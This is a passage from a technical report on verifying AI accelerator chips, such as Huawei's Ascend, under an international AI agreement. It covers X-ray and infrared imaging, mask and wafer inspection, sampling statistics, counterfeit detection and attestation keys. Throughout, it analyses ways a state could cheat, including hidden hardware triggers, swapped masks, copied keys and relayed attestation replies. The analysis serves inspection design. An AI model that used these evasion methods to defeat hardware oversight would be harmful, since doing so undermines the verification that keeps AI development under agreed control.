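| Swiss laminography, reported 2020 | 19 nm | Circle 40 µm across | 60 hours | 27 years |
| Swiss record, 2024 | 4 nm | Less than 5 µm across | 40 hours | More than 1,100 years |
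| Argonne, United States, 2025 | 50 nm | 20 × 20 µm | 1 minute | 9 days |
| US standards institute (NIST), 2026 | 75–80 nm | About 25 × 10 µm | 10 hours | 23 years |

Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reported that an upgrade of the Swiss synchrotron could in theory cut the 40 hours to one. If the laminography scans sped up by the same factor, imaging the block would take about eight months. In 2025 the group that set the record still wrote that X-ray methods of this kind lack the throughput for large-scale chip inspection (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*). The group plans to save time by taking fewer measurements from some angles, which is possible because chips consist of flat layers.

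The Argonne result comes from *Nano-laminography with a transmission X-ray microscope* (2025). The researchers used a lens to form the image, which is much faster than scanning point by point but less sharp. At 50 nanometres, this method could check the upper wiring of an Ascend chip but not its finest wires. The estimated nine days for the block is close to the week that one SEM beam would need at the speed assumed earlier, and the X-ray scan covers all the layers at once. The estimate leaves out positioning the sample, which took longer than the scans.

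Fonseca and colleagues at NIST imaged a chip without a synchrotron. They aimed an electron microscope's beam at a thin platinum film on the back of the chip, which made the film give off X-rays. A better detector made the measurement about 20 times faster than the group's earlier measurement, and they think they could have made a similar image in less than two hours. Even at that speed, imaging the block would take more than four years. The chip was also made with an old 130-nanometre process.

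Imaging described as "non-destructive" can still require altering the chip. The NIST team had thinned its chip until only six circuit layers remained. *BeST* (Gruen, Paetzold and colleagues, 2026) describes imaging a 40-nanometre microcontroller at a German synchrotron after exposing the chip and thinning it from the back. The Argonne team left 0.2 millimetres of silicon in place, but its sample was only 2 millimetres wide, and some samples suffered radiation and heat damage while the team was positioning them. Chip size is another obstacle. The Swiss laminography instrument can cover 12 by 12 millimetres, according to *LamNI*, but an Ascend 950 compute die has nearly three times that area.

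For now, wire-level X-ray imaging is more useful as a supplement to delayering than as a test for working chips. Inspectors would have to establish that a chip still works normally after a long X-ray exposure before returning it to service.

### Infrared light through the back

Silicon is nearly transparent to infrared light with wavelengths above about 1,000 nanometres. Many processors sit face down in their packages, so an infrared camera can image the transistors and lowest wires through the back of the die. Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer who writes as "bunnie", developed a method called IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) to do this. He wants people to be able to check security chips whose makers don't allow inspection, according to bunniestudios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*. The method works on some chips already soldered to a circuit board, according to bunniestudios' *Designing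 The Light Source for IRIS* (2024).

Huang's machine shines infrared light on the back of the chip and photographs the reflection. Each photograph covers a patch 0.8 millimetres wide, and software joins overlapping photographs into a picture of the whole chip. bunniestudios' *Automated Stitching of Chip Images* (2024) describes the steps. Huang originally had to focus each image by hand and choose the best of dozens. The automated machine does this in minutes, according to *Andrew "bunnie" Huang's IRIS Robot Peers Behind Silicon Chips*. A 400-square-millimetre compute die would need about 1,000 photographs, assuming square images with a 20% overlap.

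The wavelength of the light limits the detail. A microscope can separate two points only if they are at least

d = λ ÷ (2 × NA)

apart, where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects. In air, NA can't exceed 1, so the limit at 1,000 nanometres is about 500. Fifteen of the closest wires on N+3 would fit in that distance.

At this scale, infrared images can still show where the chip's memory blocks are, how many computing cores it has, and whether something the size of the security block is where the layout puts it. They might therefore expose a swapped die that a package scan would miss.

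Infrared images can limit how much hidden memory a chip could contain. Huang's *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (bunniestudios, 2026) shows that infrared light can't resolve a single memory cell at 22 nanometres, but that the image still constrains how many bits a memory block holds. Secure boot normally checks all the memory it knows about, but malicious code could be in memory that the designer didn't declare. For example, if a memory block on a newer chip measures 100 by 100 micrometres and each cell takes up 0.03 square micrometres, the block can hold at most about 333,000 bits, or 42 kilobytes. If the designer declared only 16 kilobytes, inspectors can ask what the remaining space is for.

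Tests that leave the chip intact would probably miss a hidden trigger. Modern chips have more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre, so a trigger made of 1,000 transistors would take up about 10 square micrometres. Infrared light could show that something occupies a patch that size, but the trigger would look like any other logic.

Infrared inspection of an AI accelerator would require inspectors to remove the cooler and any metal lid to reach the back of the compute dies, then refit them without damaging the chip. It may therefore be easiest at the packaging plant, before the lid goes on. In a memory stack, the top die would hide the ones below it.

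### Replacing the golden chip

Many of these methods compare the chip with a reference. Layout files can serve as the reference for X-ray and infrared images, but no file gives the expected power use of a chip with no hidden changes precisely enough for fingerprinting.

Without a golden chip, inspectors could create a substitute by measuring chips before taking some of them apart:

1. Measure the power, timing and infrared image of a large group of chips, under the same conditions.
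2. Choose some of the chips at random, after the measurements, and delayer them.
3. Compare the delayered chips with the layout that the design reviewers studied.
4. If they match, use the measurements of the group as the reference for chips in service.

*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), which concerns chips that protect data from their owners, similarly recommends combining destructive imaging with a "cut-and-choose" protocol. The maker hands over a batch of chips without being able to predict which ones the inspector will open. The inspector opens a random selection and accepts the rest only if the opened chips are sound.

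Inspectors need to measure many chips to estimate accurately how much honest chips vary. With ten reference chips, the estimate of the standard deviation, σ, would typically be off by about 24%, and with 100 chips by about 7%. Delayering 100 chips would be expensive, but measuring 1,000 and delayering a random few is realistic. If the 1,000 chips' measurements form a single cluster, the delayered chips provide some evidence about the others. Infrared imaging requires fewer chips, because honest chips from the same masks should look almost the same.

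The substitute has two weaknesses. Any backdoor in the disclosed layout becomes part of the reference, and the measurements can miss small differences between chips. If a few chips contain a 300-cell trigger, their fingerprints will look normal, and the inspectors will find the trigger only if they happen to open one of those chips.

Inspectors could also compare chips from different lots without opening any. If a factory altered only some lots, those chips might form a separate cluster. This works poorly for power and speed, since unaltered lots also differ in both. Relative measurements, such as the difference between two path delays, are more useful because normal variation between lots tends to shift both delays together. Images are better still, since normal manufacturing variation doesn't move a memory block.

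Comparing production lots can't reveal a change that all of them share. It can also raise false suspicion, because honest makers revise their masks to correct mistakes, and the Ascend 910C may contain dies from more than one factory. The inspected state would therefore have to declare every revision and factory in advance, and the inspectors would need to open some chips from each.

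## Inspecting masks and wafers, and deciding how many chips to take apart

Inspectors who examine only finished chips see only the end of a process that usually takes about three months. Inside the factory, they could check the masks before they are used, examine layers as they are formed on the wafer, and count what goes in and what comes out. Baker and colleagues list manufacturing oversight as a possible addition or alternative to delayering a random sample of chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests inspecting chip factories to confirm, for example, that they make only authorised designs. For an Ascend chip, inspectors would need access to SMIC's plants, whoever makes the masks, and the packaging firms.

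### Checking the masks

The printing machine uses the same mask to expose the wafer one rectangle at a time, so a change on the mask appears on every die printed from that part of it. Because an accidental flaw would spoil whole wafers, mask makers already scan each finished mask and compare it with the design file. Inspectors could repeat the comparison with their own equipment.

Checking masks takes far less work than checking chips one by one. The pattern on a mask is four times as wide as the pattern it prints, so a microscope can image the mask with 20-nanometre pixels instead of the 5-nanometre pixels it would use on the chip, and the number of pixels stays the same. At 10 million pixels a second, imaging the area that prints a 5-square-millimetre security block would take 5.6 hours per mask. A process like SMIC's N+3 needs roughly 80 masks, because a factory without extreme-ultraviolet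 machines has to print its finest layers in several passes. One microscope could image the block on all 80 in about 19 days. Imaging the block on a single finished chip takes about a week, but the mask results would apply to every chip those masks go on to print.

Inspecting masks would also reveal dopant changes, which ordinary images of a finished chip don't show. The factory doses a whole wafer at once and uses a mask to control which transistors receive the dopants. To change the doping of only a few transistors, it would normally have to alter that mask, and the alteration would be visible as a change of outline.

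Even a mask made in good faith differs from the chip's layout, because the mask maker adjusts the shapes and may split one layer across several masks. Inspectors would need either the maker's correction rules, which SMIC would want to keep secret, or software that predicts what a mask will print. They would also have to check the whole mask, because it may hold more than one copy of the die and a cheat could alter only one. A standard lithography machine can expose an area of up to 26 by 33 millimetres at once, which has room for two dies the size of the Ascend 950's.

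Inspectors then have to make sure that the factory uses the masks they checked. Dorschel and colleagues point out that someone could alter a mask set in transit or from inside the factory. Tamper-evident seals would protect masks in transport and storage. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes the seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts on nuclear material, each with its own identifier. Seals are impractical for masks in daily use, which leave their containers too often. For those masks, inspectors could point cameras at the mask store and compare its records with the printing machines' logs of which mask they loaded.

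A second set of masks is the obvious way to make a few bad chips among many good ones, but it isn't proof of cheating, since busy factories keep duplicates and replace worn masks. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) gives the example of a factory that makes at least 100 smart cards for a bank and uses a separate mask to put a trojan in a few of them. Standard tests would probably miss the trojan. The factory doesn't need to remember which cards it altered, because the same later event can trigger the trojan in all of them.

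Cheating might require swapping only one or two masks. Designers often scatter spare gates across a chip so they can fix late mistakes by changing only the wiring. A dishonest designer could include spare gates in the disclosed layout, and the factory could later use a different wiring mask to connect them into a bypass. Trippel and colleagues, who assume an honest designer, explain that an untrusted factory would struggle to make such a change because it must find empty space on a die that it can't enlarge, run a wire to a critical signal, and finish without delaying production. If one government directs both the designer and the factory, the designer can leave the space and prepare the second version of the wiring years in advance.

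The agreement could forbid spare gates near the security block and require the designer to fill the empty space there with cells whose removal would be noticeable. Filling the whole die this way is impractical because it leaves too little room for wires. Trippel and colleagues measured more than 60 layouts with existing protections of this kind and found that none eliminated every opportunity to alter the chip, so the rule would make changes harder but wouldn't prevent them.

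### Looking at wafers part-way through production

Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors examine a sample of chips midway through production. At that point the upper wiring does not yet cover the transistors, so technicians can image them without delayering. A wafer holds about 140 copies of the Ascend 950 die that went through every machine together, so a laboratory that strips copies down to different layers and images them in parallel has less reason to worry that the copies differ.

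Each wafer permanently removed from production would have become about 20 finished chips, assuming the illustrative 35% yield and a 20% loss in packaging. Taking 300 wafers a year would therefore reduce output by about 6,000 chips, or 0.6% of the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

Inspectors could return most wafers instead. Factories already put production wafers under electron microscopes to measure line widths, then send them on to the next step. Inspectors could use such a microscope to image the security block on whichever layer is exposed. At the speed assumed above, this would delay the wafer by 5.6 hours, although some steps must start sooner because a fresh surface reacts with air.

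Each inspection of a wafer covers only the layers printed so far. Once the factory knows which wafer the inspectors have examined, it can process that wafer honestly from then on. The inspectors would therefore have to choose a new wafer at random for every layer. Over a year, they would check each layer on many wafers without following any one wafer to the end.

The factory's other instruments are less useful to inspectors than they might appear:

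- **Optical scanners** search whole wafers for dust and scratches, usually by comparing each die with its neighbours. If a change is on the mask, the neighbours have it too, and the scanner sees no difference.
- **Line-width microscopes** measure a few spots that the factory's engineers chose in advance.
- **Electrical testers** run the designer's own test program on each die, so they will pass a hidden override that the program never triggers.

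An optical scanner could help more if inspectors compared each new wafer with stored scans of a reference wafer that a laboratory later took apart and found to match the layout. This might reveal that the factory had swapped a mask for some lots. Before relying on this comparison, inspectors would need to test it with planted changes to find out how small a change it can detect. They would also need to guard against doctored tools, for example by running a test wafer whose flaws the factory doesn't know about.

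A factory can also use an electron beam to draw on a wafer without a mask. This is far too slow for normal production but might be fast enough to add a few wires to a few hundred wafers. Inspectors would have to find out whether the site has such a machine and, if so, watch it.

### Counting wafers, dies and packages

A mask check is of no use if the factory makes extra chips off the books. In the appendix to his 2023 report, Baker proposes three checks on under-reported production: instruments on the chip-making machines or their power supply, monitoring of the factory's purchases, and continuous monitoring of everything that crosses the factory's perimeter. The counts should balance at each stage. For wafers,

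started = finished + scrapped + increase in wafers still in production.

The figures below follow from Epoch AI's estimate, using the same assumed yield and packaging loss.

| Stage | Ascend 950s in a year | How a cheat could hide chips |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | 54,600 | Leave wafers out of the records or label them as another product |
| Dies printed | 7.6 million | Follows from the wafer count |
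| Working dies | 2.7 million | Record working dies as failures |
| Packages assembled | 1.3 million | Send dies to an undeclared packaging line |
| Working packages | 1.07 million | Record working packages as failures |

The wafer count should be exact, because factories give each wafer its own number. But Ascend chips take up only about a fifth of SMIC's advanced output, so Ascend wafers could be passed off as phone processors. The difference would be visible on the wafer, where the dies form a grid, because an Ascend 950 die has about three times the area of a Kirin phone chip. Cameras at a few machines might be enough to check that the grid matches the declared product.

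Yield is harder to check. If the factory reports 34% when the real figure is 35%, it can hide about 76,000 working dies, enough for 30,000 packaged chips. Yield also varies from lot to lot even when the factory reports it honestly, so inspectors can't treat a one-point shortfall as suspicious.

They could deal with this by requiring the factory to keep its failed dies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would treat broken and defective AI chips as working ones until inspectors have certified their destruction. If the same rule applied to dies, the factory would store about five million failures a year, which would take up only about 1.5 cubic metres. Inspectors would count them, then retest a random selection electrically. If they retested 600 and all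 failed again, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 0.5% of the store worked. That could still leave up to about 25,000 working dies, enough for 10,000 chips.

Watching plant gates would be less effective for chips than it was for nuclear missiles. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the exit of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk around the clock. Missiles leave a plant on railway wagons, but 25,000 Ascend dies have a total volume of about eight litres and would fit in a rucksack, so guards would have to search people as well as vehicles.

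The packaging plant is a better place to count chips, because packages are bulkier than dies and need other scarce parts. Each package needs a fixed amount of memory, so inspectors could compare the memory that CXMT and XMC deliver with the number of packages declared. Under the MIRI draft, monitoring would cover the production of high-bandwidth memory and logic chips, as well as testing, packaging and assembly.

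### Undeclared lines and undeclared factories

A state could also make chips without the feature on undeclared machines. Inside a known plant, Baker would have inspectors search for these machines and compare the building with its declared plans to find hidden rooms. They would also monitor purchases and watch the perimeter for machine parts going in and chips coming out. For undeclared plants, he suggests satellite images, equipment suppliers' sales records, and challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspect site at short notice.

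An advanced chip factory is hard to hide. Trippel and colleagues cite an estimate that building a leading-edge one would cost $15–20 billion by 2020. Foreign companies' sales records are less reassuring in China's case, because they don't cover machines that China makes for itself.

Baker's review of nuclear inspections suggests that outside information would matter more than routine visits. The IAEA had investigated undeclared nuclear facilities in four countries, and its ordinary procedures did not prompt any of those investigations. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, tips from intelligence agencies were the main or only reason it began looking. In Iraq, it had special powers after the Gulf War.

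Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, another MIRI report, propose inspectors and cameras inside chip factories, interviews with employees and audits of stock. They would also register the main production sites and require companies to document each transfer of components. They rate inspection and continuous monitoring of factories as highly feasible within a year. They give tracking raw materials and parts only a medium rating, estimate that it would take one to three years, and are unsure whether the materials are specific enough to AI chips to be worth tracking. These ratings assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of September 2001, and Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of them.

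The MIRI draft would require any plant that can't be monitored to stop producing AI chips. This would remove the doubt about the plant, but it would hurt a country with few advanced factories. Before discussing any inspection, negotiators would also have to settle whether the rule applied to Huawei's two dedicated factories, whose ownership is unclear.

### How many chips to open

Even with inspectors in the factory, the inspecting side would want to take some finished chips apart, because a mask check can't show that the factory used those masks for every lot. Suppose that a share f of the chips is bad, that inspectors open n chips chosen at random, and that they recognise a bad chip with probability q when they open one. Each opened chip exposes the violation with probability qf. The probability that at least one does so is

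P = 1 − (1 − qf)ⁿ.

Solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − qf),

which for P = 95% is roughly 3 ÷ (qf). The table gives the number of chips that inspectors would have to open.

| Share of bad chips | Inspectors always recognise a bad chip (q = 1) | They recognise half of them (q = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The formula doesn't include the total number of chips, so if 1% are bad, 299 samples are enough whether the state has 50,000 chips or a million. But a state that wants to break the agreement needs a certain number of chips, and in a larger total those chips are a smaller share and harder to find. Baker assumes that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. Among 1.07 million Ascend 950s, 10,000 bad chips are 0.93% of the total, so inspectors would need 320 samples for 95% detection. If 100,000 were bad,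 they would need 31.

Imaging one security block on each of 299 chips would also take one microscope almost six years at a week per block, and about 34 times as long at the speed of the 2023 experiment by Puschner and colleagues. Inspectors can save time by imaging fewer layers on more chips. Suppose a chip has 30 layers and any useful change affects at least three. If inspectors image ten randomly chosen layers of each chip, their sample will include an altered layer in about 72% of altered chips. If 1% of chips are bad, inspectors would need 416 chips instead of 299, but only 4,160 layer images instead of 8,970.

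The formula assumes that each failure to recognise a bad chip is independent, as if a speck of dust had happened to hide the change. Some failures are the same on every chip. If the factory has swapped two cells that look identical in the images, opening more chips won't help. Let c be the probability that the method can detect this kind of change at all. If it can always detect the change whenever c is satisfied, the overall probability is

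P = c × [1 − (1 − f)ⁿ],

which never exceeds c. If inspectors think there is an 80% chance that their method would detect whatever the other side has done, no sample size will take them above 80%. At that point, money is better spent on a second imaging method than on more chips.

Bad chips would also come in batches. The factory prints a whole wafer with the same mask, and would probably swap masks for whole lots of 25 wafers. To make 10,000 bad packages, it would need about 510 wafers, or 20 lots. If inspectors opened 300 dies from 300 different wafers, they would have a 94% chance of including a bad one. If they took the 300 dies from only six wafers, 50 from each, the chance would fall below 6%, because the 50 dies from one wafer are nearly always all good or all bad. The best plan is therefore to take one die from each of many wafers, spread over as many lots as possible. Since a mask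 may carry two copies of the die, the samples should include both.

A state might accept less than a 95% chance of detection. If 1% of the chips are bad, opening 69 gives an even chance of finding one, and those odds may be enough to deter a government from cheating. If inspectors spread 299 samples over a year, they may not find the first bad chip until December, after the inspected state has been using such chips for months. To have a 95% chance of catching a 1% violation within each quarter, they would need about 1,200 samples a year.

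### Who chooses the samples

These probabilities hold only if the inspected side cannot predict or influence which chips the inspectors open. Suppose that 1% of the chips are bad, but the factory can move nine-tenths of the bad ones out of reach before the inspectors choose. Bad chips then make up only 0.1% of those the inspectors can sample, and the chance that 299 samples will include one drops from 95% to 26%. If the factory supplies the samples itself, the chance is close to zero.

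Companies may already have an incentive to stage inspections. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) uses the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server maker, to illustrate how people can forge an on-site inspection. The men, who included an executive and a senior employee, are accused of conspiring to smuggle chips to China.

The inspected side should declare every wafer, die and package by number before anyone chooses which ones to inspect. This order offers some protection. Baker recommends inspections at random times and short notice, and a minimum period for which storage sites and data centres must hold chips before shipping them on. Without such a period, a site could always claim that it had just shipped the chips the inspectors asked for. If the packaging plant held each Ascend 950 for two weeks, inspectors arriving on any day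 would find about 41,000 to choose from.

The inspected side also has reasons to distrust the choice, since inspectors might pick the wafers that would teach them most about SMIC's process. To make the choice jointly, each side could write down a secret number and give the other a sealed copy. They would then open both, add the numbers, and use the sum to select from the declared list. Neither side could control the result without knowing the other's number in advance.

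### What inspections would cost, and why factories would object

Baker's April 2023 cost estimates used almost the same sampling formula. He aimed for a 90% chance of detection and conservatively assumed that the world had 2.5 billion AI chips usable for a violation, so inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year. By comparison, the IAEA checked 25,000 seals a year and, by his estimate, counted 140,000 items. For one country's output of 1.07 million Ascend 950s, the same formula gives only 24 to 246 chips a year.

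Baker also estimated that inspections would cost 0.006% of gross world product in lost output if examining one chip put 100 chips out of use for a day and AI chips produced all of the world's income. He put the cost of IAEA inspections at about 0.002%, assuming each nuclear plant loses two days of production a year. Baker calls these figures extremely rough. They also assume that the chips return to use the next day, whereas delayering destroys them. In his most demanding case, inspectors would examine 0.023% of the chips each year, so destroying every chip they examined would still be a small loss. The laboratory work would probably cost more than the destroyed chips.

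The estimates assume that inspectors can verify a factory's production without interrupting it, for example by monitoring what goes into and comes out of its machines. Baker warns that costs could be much higher if they can't. At the 240,000 advanced wafers a year implied by Tom's Hardware's figures, SMIC would lose about 660 wafers for each day of stopped production, most of them for customers who have nothing to do with AI.

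Factories would also object to the risk of contamination. People shed skin and fibres, and a single particle can ruin a die, so modern plants carry wafers in sealed pods and keep staff away from them. A wafer that has left the clean area generally can't go back. Inspectors would do the least harm by staying outside and operating microscopes already inside, but they would then depend on equipment the factory maintains.

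The counts and images would also expose trade secrets. Yield is among a chip factory's most closely guarded figures, and inspectors need it to reconcile their counts. Mask corrections and images of half-finished wafers would show how SMIC makes fine wires without extreme-ultraviolet machines. Baker thinks checking the chip-making machines directly might be feasible, but could be harder, more disruptive and a greater threat to secrets than examining chips soon after production. Some of the methods that protect chip designs could also limit what inspectors learn about the manufacturing process.

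If the agreement were reciprocal, China would want the same access to the factories that make American AI chips. Many of these belong to TSMC in Taiwan, which would have to agree to admit inspectors from Beijing or from a neutral body that Beijing trusted. American negotiators might therefore ask for less access to SMIC than they would like.

A factory that kept inspectors off its production floor could still hand over one randomly chosen die from every lot. For the Ascend 950, this would be about 2,200 dies a year, less than 0.1% of the working ones. Imaging one secretly chosen layer of the security block on each die would take one microscope about 17 months, or three microscopes less than six months. If the factory had swapped masks for 20 whole lots and the change affected three of the 30 layers, the images would have an 88% chance of including an altered layer from at least one of those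 lots.

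## Counterfeit chips, copied keys and firmware

Even a perfect factory inspection shows only that the chips were sound when they left the plant. Months later, inspectors in a data centre would find thousands of packages marked Ascend 950 and would need to know whether these were the chips they had sampled. For them, a counterfeit is any chip passed off as an inspected, compliant one, and the maker itself could supply it.

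### When the forger is the maker

In ordinary trade, a counterfeiter imitates or misuses another company's product. *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* (Forte and Chakraborty, 2018) quotes the US Commerce Department's 2010 definition, which covers unauthorised copies, chips that don't meet the original maker's design or performance standards, chips from unauthorised contractors, defective or used chips sold as new, and chips with false markings or documents.

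Most of this definition uses the original maker as the standard. If Huawei made a second version of the 950 with a decoy security block and sold it under the same name, the package and markings would be genuine. Whether the chip matched the maker's design would depend on which design Huawei chose to show.

An earlier tutorial, *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* (2014), lists recycled, remarked, overproduced, cloned, defective and falsely documented parts. *COUNTERFOIL*, by Dhanuskodi, Li and Holcomb, cites research that attributes 80% of incidents to recycled and remarked chips. A state trying to evade a logging agreement would have little use for those. It would want overproduced chips, with false documents to cover them. Overproduction normally means that a factory runs extra wafers without the designer's knowledge, but here the designer could be complicit. Cost would also be less of a deterrent.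 *COUNTERFOIL* considers only counterfeiters seeking a profit and leaves out governments willing to spend heavily on a forgery.

### What the commercial tests can still find

The *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016), from the engineering standards body SAE International, sets out tests for electronic parts that buyers cannot trace to the original maker. According to ERAI, an organisation that tracks suspect parts, the standard comes with 11 separate sheets on test methods.

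SAE warns that "no amount of testing can confirm an item as authentic", because confirmation requires an unbroken chain of custody back to an authorised manufacturer. For an Ascend chip, even an unbroken chain would lead back to the party under suspicion. SAE adds that the tests may detect malicious tampering, but that it did not design the current version to do so.

| Test | What it finds in ordinary trade | Value against a maker's own look-alikes |
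|---|---|---|
| Markings and surface | Sanded or reprinted labels | Almost none, since the maker prints genuine labels |
| X-ray fluorescence | Materials that differ from the genuine part's | Little, unless the look-alikes come from another packaging line |
| X-ray images | A die or internal wiring that differs from a known sample | Some, for extra, missing or differently sized dies |
| Electrical tests | Worn, slow or defective parts | Some, for a missing or dead security block |
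| Opening the package | A die with the wrong markings or layout | Some, for undeclared die versions |
| Delayering and imaging | A circuit that differs from the genuine one | High, but the test destroys the chip |

The tests are much less useful where they depend on a known genuine part. SAE International's *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by X-Ray Fluorescence Test Methods* relies on counterfeits being likely to contain somewhat different materials, but a maker can use the same materials for a genuine chip and an altered one. Standard electrical screening, as Thummala and colleagues describe it, compares leakage currents, signal timing and the voltages at which transistors switch, all of which could look normal in an altered chip from the same production line. Similarly, *Silicon Dating (2020)* notes that recycled chips pass simple external tests because they were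 built to the original maker's specifications.

Some of the methods also work without the maker's help. When no genuine sample is available, SAE International's *AS6171/5 Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Radiological Test Methods* (2022) recommends comparing parts within a uniform group. Inspectors could X-ray Ascend packages from many lots and look for a minority that differ, but this would not detect a wrong die that was in every package. SAE International also notes that opening packages may show changes the manufacturer has made to a part's design or manufacturing process.

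Another approach is to identify the factory that made a chip. *Electronic Forensic Techniques for Manufacturer Attribution*, by Helinski, Cole and colleagues at Sandia, a US national laboratory, describes an attempt to derive a factory's signature using small circuits inside the chip that measure variation in the manufacturing process. Such a signature might show that a die came from an undeclared plant. Huawei would design the measuring circuits, so reviewers would have to check them along with the security block.

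### How a chip proves its identity

Physical tests are slow, so an agreement would rely on attestation for everyday checks. In a typical scheme, this takes four steps:

1. **Create the keys.** The chip needs a private key d, which is a secret random number, and a public key Q = dG, where G is a fixed point on an agreed mathematical curve. Calculating Q from d is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to calculate d from Q.
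2. **Register the public half.** The inspecting side records Q next to the chip's serial number.
3. **Sign a message.** The message contains the inspector's random number and the log counter, as before, plus the chip's serial number and a measurement of its firmware. The chip signs it with d.
4. **Check the signature.** The inspector tests the signature against the message and Q. The test succeeds only if the signer knew d.

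A commercial customer usually leaves registration to the chip's maker, which certifies that the public key Q belongs to a genuine chip. In an inspection of Ascend chips, Huawei could sign a certificate for any key it liked.

The signature check does not depend on where the private key d is stored. If Huawei kept a copy of each key, an ordinary server could build and sign the same messages. A look-alike chip with no working log could pass the inspector's random number to that server and return an answer that passes the check, with whatever counter value the operator wanted. The server could also answer for chips that had moved to an undeclared site, or for chips that had never existed. One modern processor core can produce more than 10,000 such signatures a second, enough to answer for all 160,000 chips in DeepSeek's planned data centre in under 16 seconds.

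An operator could also cheat without copying a key, by making a non-compliant chip forward the number to a compliant chip elsewhere. Timing the replies would not reliably expose this, because a signal in optical fibre travels 10 kilometres and back in about a tenth of a millisecond, while a small security block may need several milliseconds to sign.

Inspectors can rule out outside help for one chip at a time. They would take the chip out of its server, connect it to their own equipment, shield it from other signals and send it the number. A correct reply shows that the package contains the key, although a copy may still exist elsewhere.

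Estonia's identity cards show how key generation can go wrong. Each card contains a chip that holds the owner's private keys. *Estonian Electronic Identity Card* reported that the manufacturer had generated some of these keys outside the chip, contrary to the security requirements. In several cases it had put the same key into different people's cards, which let them impersonate one another. Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional* reported that more than 70,000 cards had keys generated outside the chip. According to the newspaper, experts found that the manufacturer, Gemalto, had programmed its machines to do this to avoid long queues. Gemalto denied wrongdoing.

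Estonia was a paying customer and had written the requirements, but it learned of the problem only after people were using the cards. A chip with a copied key works normally, so inspectors can't detect the copy by testing the chip and have to prevent copying when the key is created.

### Creating keys that neither side can copy

The packaging plant would be a practical place to create the keys. Inspectors could watch as each finished chip generated its own private key and sent out only the public half. This would stop the maker from loading a key prepared earlier.

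It would not protect against a bad random number generator, like the sabotaged one described earlier. Estonia also had a problem of this kind. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in keys generated on chips made by Infineon, a German company, that could let an attacker work out a private key from the matching public key. The flaw potentially affected almost 750,000 cards, according to Schneier on Security's *Security Flaw in Estonian National ID Card* (2017). In IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president*, former president Toomas Hendrik Ilves claimed that Infineon had discovered the flaw in February and that neither it nor Gemalto had told Estonia. The government learned of the flaw from Czech researchers in late August.

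The two states could reduce their reliance on the chip's generator by each contributing part of the key:

1. The chip generates a secret number a and announces A = aG.
2. The inspectors generate their own secret number b and send it directly into the chip from their own equipment.
3. The chip adds the two to form its private key, d = a + b, and announces its public key Q.
4. The inspectors check that Q = A + bG.

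The equation holds only if the chip has used b. A maker that kept a copy of a would still not know d, and the inspectors, who know b but not a, could not forge signatures either. The chip must announce A before it receives b. Otherwise, a dishonest chip could choose A to produce a final key that its maker already knew.

The inspected side must also never see b. The equipment can keep b secret until it reaches the chip's pins, but a malicious block could leak it afterwards, for example inside the random part of its signatures. Joint key creation therefore depends on the earlier review of the block and on the comparison of its silicon with the design. The block must also resist attack by people who own the chip and have years to work on it. O'Gara and colleagues consider robust protection against tampering, potentially by state-level attackers, essential. The process need not be slow. At ten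 seconds per chip, one station would need about 124 days to process the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

#### Keys from physical variation

Some chips derive a secret from their own manufacturing variation. No two transistors are exactly alike, so when a chip powers up, many of its memory cells tend to settle at 0 or 1 in a pattern specific to that chip. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function (PUF). MIT News describes a commercial version in tags on camera packages. The checker accepts a tag if at least 96 bits of its response match. If responses are 128 bits long, a random response would pass about six times in a billion.

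With a physically unclonable function (PUF), nobody has to write a key into the chip or leave one in permanent storage. The PUF's hardware is difficult to copy, but its output is a number that can be copied. If the maker can read that number during testing, a server can later use it without the chip. Reviewers would have to confirm that the output never leaves the security block, including in test mode. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2024) report in *Surface-Based Authentication System for Integrated Circuit Chips* that electronic PUFs are sensitive to ageing, temperature and power-supply noise, so the block also needs error-correction circuitry.

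A maker can also produce matching chips on purpose. The MIT AI Hardware Program (2026) announced a manufacturing method for authenticating chips by their fingerprints without storing secret information outside them. According to All About Circuits, transistors on two chips share an electrical breakdown during manufacture, which gives the chips related responses. In prototypes made on a 65-nanometre process, the paired fingerprints were 98.4% consistent on average. At that rate, about 126 of 128 bits would agree, far above the 96 that the camera tags require. The engineers developed the method for a legitimate use, and it needs special circuits that reviewers should notice in the design, but inspectors still can't assume that a PUF is unique.

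#### Signing the register and cancelling keys

Both states could sign every entry in the register of public keys. Huawei could then make extra chips but could not enrol them on its own. Inspectors should also search the register for repeated public keys, which would have exposed duplicates like those in Estonia. They should also send random numbers to many chips at once to see whether each one answers.

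Revocation cancels a key that can no longer be trusted. Baker and colleagues point out that cryptographic systems commonly support it, so a stolen key need not cause permanent harm. But someone has to discover the theft first, which is hard because copying a key leaves no trace on the chip. Revocation is more useful for removing an authority that inspectors already distrust, especially the maker's authority to approve firmware.

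### Start-up code in the silicon

A signature from a uniquely held key still says little if the wrong software controls the block. To identify its software, a chip calculates a hash of the code, a short number that changes unpredictably if even one bit of the code changes. Each stage of start-up measures the next before running it:

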